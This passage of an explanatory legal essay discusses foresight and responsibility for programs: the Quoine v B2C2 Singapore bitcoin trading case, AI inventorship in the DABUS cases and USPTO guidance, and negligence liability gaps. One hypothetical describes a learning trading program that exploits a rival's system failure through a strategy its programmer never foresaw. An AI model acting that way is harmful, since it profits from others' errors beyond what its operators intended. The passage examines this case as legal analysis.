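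Over the next six days, the remaining offers ran out. Late on 19 April, this led the exchange's software to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough assets to cover their loans. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available. The first offers cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, and the next ones between 0.05 and 1. Then, at 11.52 pm, the program of another market maker, B2C2, offered ether at about 10 bitcoin. The exchange accepted because there were no cheaper offers left.

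B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the usual price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's software took more than 3,000 of those bitcoin from an account that held 13.5.

Maxime Boonen, who had written almost all of B2C2's program, set the price of 10. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange and would have stopped if there were none, so Boonen gave it fixed fallback prices of 10 bitcoin for selling an ether and 0.00001 for buying one. He had previously used a selling price close to infinity, then one of about 50. He chose 10 in June 2016, partly because the exchange might have rejected a higher price and partly because he wanted a price that B2C2 would not regret if somebody accepted it.

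A driver who packs a spare tyre foresees that she may have a puncture, but the tyre doesn't. Similarly, Boonen foresaw that the market might become empty. His program had a price ready for that situation, but nothing in the judges' description of it suggests that it forecast an empty market.

### Looking for a state of mind

The next morning, Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was unilateral mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. For example, if a shop advertises a $900 laptop for $9 by mistake, a customer who realises this and orders fifty can't insist on getting them. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades with Quoine's customers until they were over.

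B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of the contract mattered, which would mean there was no relevant knowledge. Quoine asked the judge, Thorley, to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange. Thorley rejected both arguments. He thought it would be artificial to ask what the traders would have agreed face to face, because they had chosen to deal through computers.

Thorley described the programs as deterministic machines with "no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender. The cook who fills a blender and switches it on can explain why it ran, but the person who switches on trading software may have no idea how it sets prices. Thorley therefore looked to the state of mind the programmer had when writing the relevant part of the program.

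This made the case depend on what Boonen had foreseen in 2016. Thorley found that Boonen knew the exchange might run out of offers and that his program would then ask for 10 bitcoin. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would accept and had not considered in detail how such a sale might happen, though he hoped to profit if it did. To prove that Boonen knew of the mistake, Quoine had to show he believed that nobody would ever pay such a price except by mistake. Thorley found this part of the case the "most troubling", but concluded that Boonen had not believed this.

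### When the programmer's knowledge counts

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges agreed with Thorley that the contracts were binding. They also extended the relevant period, holding that a court should consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew at any time from the programming up to the contract. Boonen's knowledge would therefore have counted if he had written his program innocently but learned on 18 April that a fault was emptying Quoine's exchange, and had left the program running to take advantage of it. There was no evidence that he had learned of the fault before the trades.

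Critics of Thorley's judgment had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. Two of them said it was unrealistic to treat the programmer like Nostradamus. The majority replied that it would be enough if Boonen had foreseen, or should have foreseen, the type of mistake and had designed his program to exploit it. Likewise, an engineer can foresee that her program will produce a working antenna without foreseeing its particular design.

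The majority then seem to require more than this. They say Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" that began with the fault in Quoine's program and ended with the trades. That sounds like the detailed prediction they had just said was unnecessary. Thorley's finding that Boonen had not set out to profit from anyone's mistake better supports their conclusion.

For one of the two defences, the majority did not need to discuss Boonen's knowledge. They thought the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and that a mistake of this kind could not make the contract void. Later courts may therefore give less weight to some of what the majority said about programmers.

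### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought Thorley's test was almost impossible for Quoine to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee these particular trades or believe that every trade that could ever happen at his price would be a mistake. When people make a deal in person, a court considers the circumstances at the time to decide whether one of them must have noticed the other's error. Mance saw no reason to ignore the circumstances just because computers had made the deal.

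Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", proposed asking what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have thought if he had known what was happening. He thought such a person would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

His best evidence was an email that B2C2 sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". But Boonen testified that he had considered an error in either company's system, found no sign of one, and thought that something incredible must have happened in the market. So even a person who saw the trades might not have been sure they were a mistake. The majority answered that the traders had given up the chance to look at each deal before it became binding.

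Under Mance's test, a judge imagines how a person would have reacted to the trades, so nobody needs to have foreseen anything. Imagining that reaction is much easier than predicting the trades.

### Would the rule fit a program that learns?

Thorley limited his rule to programs like the ones in the case. He expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He also quoted Lord Briggs, a British judge who had imagined a factory staffed entirely by robots. Briggs pointed out that courts already know how to identify the governing mind of a company and expected they could do the same for robots.

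The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal define a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. They then say this means the program can't develop its own responses to changing conditions. These are different properties, because a program can learn its responses and afterwards always give the same output for the same input. The engineer's one-pass network, once trained, can give the same antenna for the same specification every time, although she never wrote a rule for choosing that antenna. If a court examined what she had in mind, it would find a method of training and a way of measuring error, but not the antenna's crooked shape.

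Suppose a trading program learns from years of data that raising prices sharply is profitable when a rival's system fails, a strategy its programmer had never thought of. If she notices the strategy in a test and leaves the program running to profit from it, the majority's longer period covers that knowledge. If she doesn't notice it, a court would have to ask whether she should have. The rule could still work, but the result would depend more on how she tested and supervised the program than on what she had in mind when she wrote it.

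This could give traders a reason not to examine their networks closely. The Singapore courts treat someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as if she knew it, but a strategy hidden in a network's millions of numbers may not be obvious to anyone.

The judges only needed to know what a person had known or would have known. None of them tried to measure how much foresight the program itself had, which Chiappetta and Mahari's scale of functional intentionality would measure.

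### A complete idea in somebody's mind

In the United States, courts identify an inventor by asking who conceived the invention. The *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) summarises the courts' test. An inventor conceives an invention when she forms in her mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be so clear that a person with ordinary skill in the field could make the invention without extensive research or experiment. The inventor must also be able to describe the invention in detail, because otherwise she can't later prove that she had a "complete mental picture" of it.

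This tests envisaging, since the inventor normally has the idea before the device exists. Despite the word "picture", the test probably doesn't require imagery. An inventor with aphantasia who could describe every part of a new pump should pass.

Conception does not require her to foresee that the pump will work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v Barr Laboratories* (1994), a case about the HIV drug AZT, the appeals court held that inventors can have a complete idea of an invention before they know whether it will work. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had thought of using AZT against HIV before outside researchers showed that it was active against the virus in human cells. The engineer with the antenna program was in the opposite position, because she knew how the antenna had to perform but had no idea of its shape.

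Before she runs the program, she has only a general goal, so she has not conceived the crooked antenna. When the design appears on her screen, she can study it and describe every bend, so she has a complete idea of the antenna before anyone has built it. It is less clear whether she formed that idea or only received it. If she had copied the design from a colleague's notebook, the colleague would be the inventor. Here the design came from a program, so perhaps nobody conceived the antenna in the legal sense.

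The result also depends on how the patent describes the invention, because the inventor must have had every claimed feature in mind. The ST5 team could say they conceived the arrangement of four identical arms, which they chose before their first search, but not the exact bends, which came from the program.

Thompson's evolved circuit would be a harder case. Thompson could list all 1,800 bits, and inventors don't normally have to understand why their inventions work. But the circuit worked slightly less well in another part of the same chip. Someone who copied the bits onto a new chip might have to experiment before the circuit worked properly, so a court could doubt that Thompson's idea was complete.

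### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents around the world on two devices: a food container with an unusually shaped wall and a flashing light for attracting attention. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor and said it had invented both devices by itself.

In *Thaler v Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler. The Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this means a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Later that year, the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. It also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to the patents.

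Neither court decided whether DABUS had conceived anything. The British judges assumed that Thaler's account of the inventions was true and still ruled against him. Similarly, a photography competition open only to residents can reject a visitor's picture without denying that she took it.

Thaler made his case harder by denying that he was the inventor. The UK Supreme Court observed that the outcome might well have been different if he had said that he invented the devices using DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool, though the devices and the way they came about would have been the same.

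Germany's Federal Court of Justice came close to that solution in 2024. It agreed that only a person can be an inventor, but it accepted an application in which Thaler named himself as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The judges evidently thought a person could contribute enough to be the inventor even if a machine produced the result.

### The American guidance of 2024 and 2025

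After *Thaler v Vidal*, American patent examiners still had to deal with people who used AI and named themselves as inventors. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that the USPTO's first guidance, from February 2024, relied on a test for joint inventors from an earlier case, *Pannu v Iolab*. Each inventor must:

- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work
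- make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention
- do more than explain what people in the field already know

Under the 2024 guidance, a person who only gave an AI system a problem to solve would probably not be an inventor. Someone who built or trained a system to find a particular kind of solution might be. An engineer who typed a specification into a program she had bought would therefore have had a weaker claim to be an inventor than the ST5 team, who wrote their own scoring function and chose the antenna's basic form.

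The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025), the office now considered using a test for joint inventors a mistake, because an AI system can't be an inventor. When one person works with a program, there is no second inventor to compare her with, so examiners should ask only whether she conceived the invention by the ordinary standard.

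The USPTO now describes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, but accepts that they may "generate ideas". It relies on older cases in which inventors took ideas and help from other people and were still the only inventors. These cases are easy to apply if a program suggests an alloy for one part of an engineer's pump, but harder if it designs the whole pump, because the engineer then has to show that she formed a complete idea in her own mind even though the program had already produced one. The USPTO does not explain in its guidance what should happen to an invention that no person conceived.

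As written, the new rule could be stricter for someone working alone, since she needs the complete idea and not just a significant contribution to it. But the USPTO generally presumes that applicants have named the right inventors, so the question may come up only when a competitor challenges a valuable patent in court, and the guidance doesn't bind the judges. In March 2026, Garg and Chagoya Cortés, in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, still treated the guidance as current and called it a significant change of policy.

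### What a reasonable person should have foreseen

Suppose a hospital sues the engineer for negligence because her crooked antenna interferes with its equipment. The court would ask whether a reasonable engineer in her position should have foreseen this kind of harm and taken precautions. It would not have to decide whether she or her program had foreseen the interference.

The harm doesn't have to happen in the way a reasonable person would expect. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer responsible because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The engineer might similarly be responsible for radio interference without being able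 to foresee which bend in the wire would cause it.

The reasonable person is imaginary, so a finding that harm was foreseeable doesn't mean that anyone foresaw it. Thorley used a similar standard to decide what Boonen ought to have known. He found that a reasonable person with Boonen's reasons for setting the price could have thought as Boonen did.

This method is limited because a machine may cause harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales considers how systems that act autonomously and adapt to new information could leave "liability gaps", in which someone suffers harm but nobody is legally responsible. It discusses the radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that people could sue them directly, as they can sue a company. The paper does not propose this or any other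 reform.

Lawmakers can also close such a gap by making somebody pay regardless of what anyone should have foreseen. In England, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable if it injures a visitor, even if he was careful, and the court doesn't have to decide whether the tiger planned the attack. Lawmakers could make the owner of a design program liable in the same way, whether or not the program had foresight.

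These rules determine who keeps the bitcoin, who can own a patent and who must compensate the hospital. Legislators can change them for reasons unrelated to how a machine works. If Parliament amended the Patents Act to allow machines to be inventors, DABUS could qualify without any change to its program. Even if researchers proved that a design network represents a whole antenna in advance and compares it with alternatives, the USPTO would still have to reject an application that named the network as the inventor, because the network is not a natural person.
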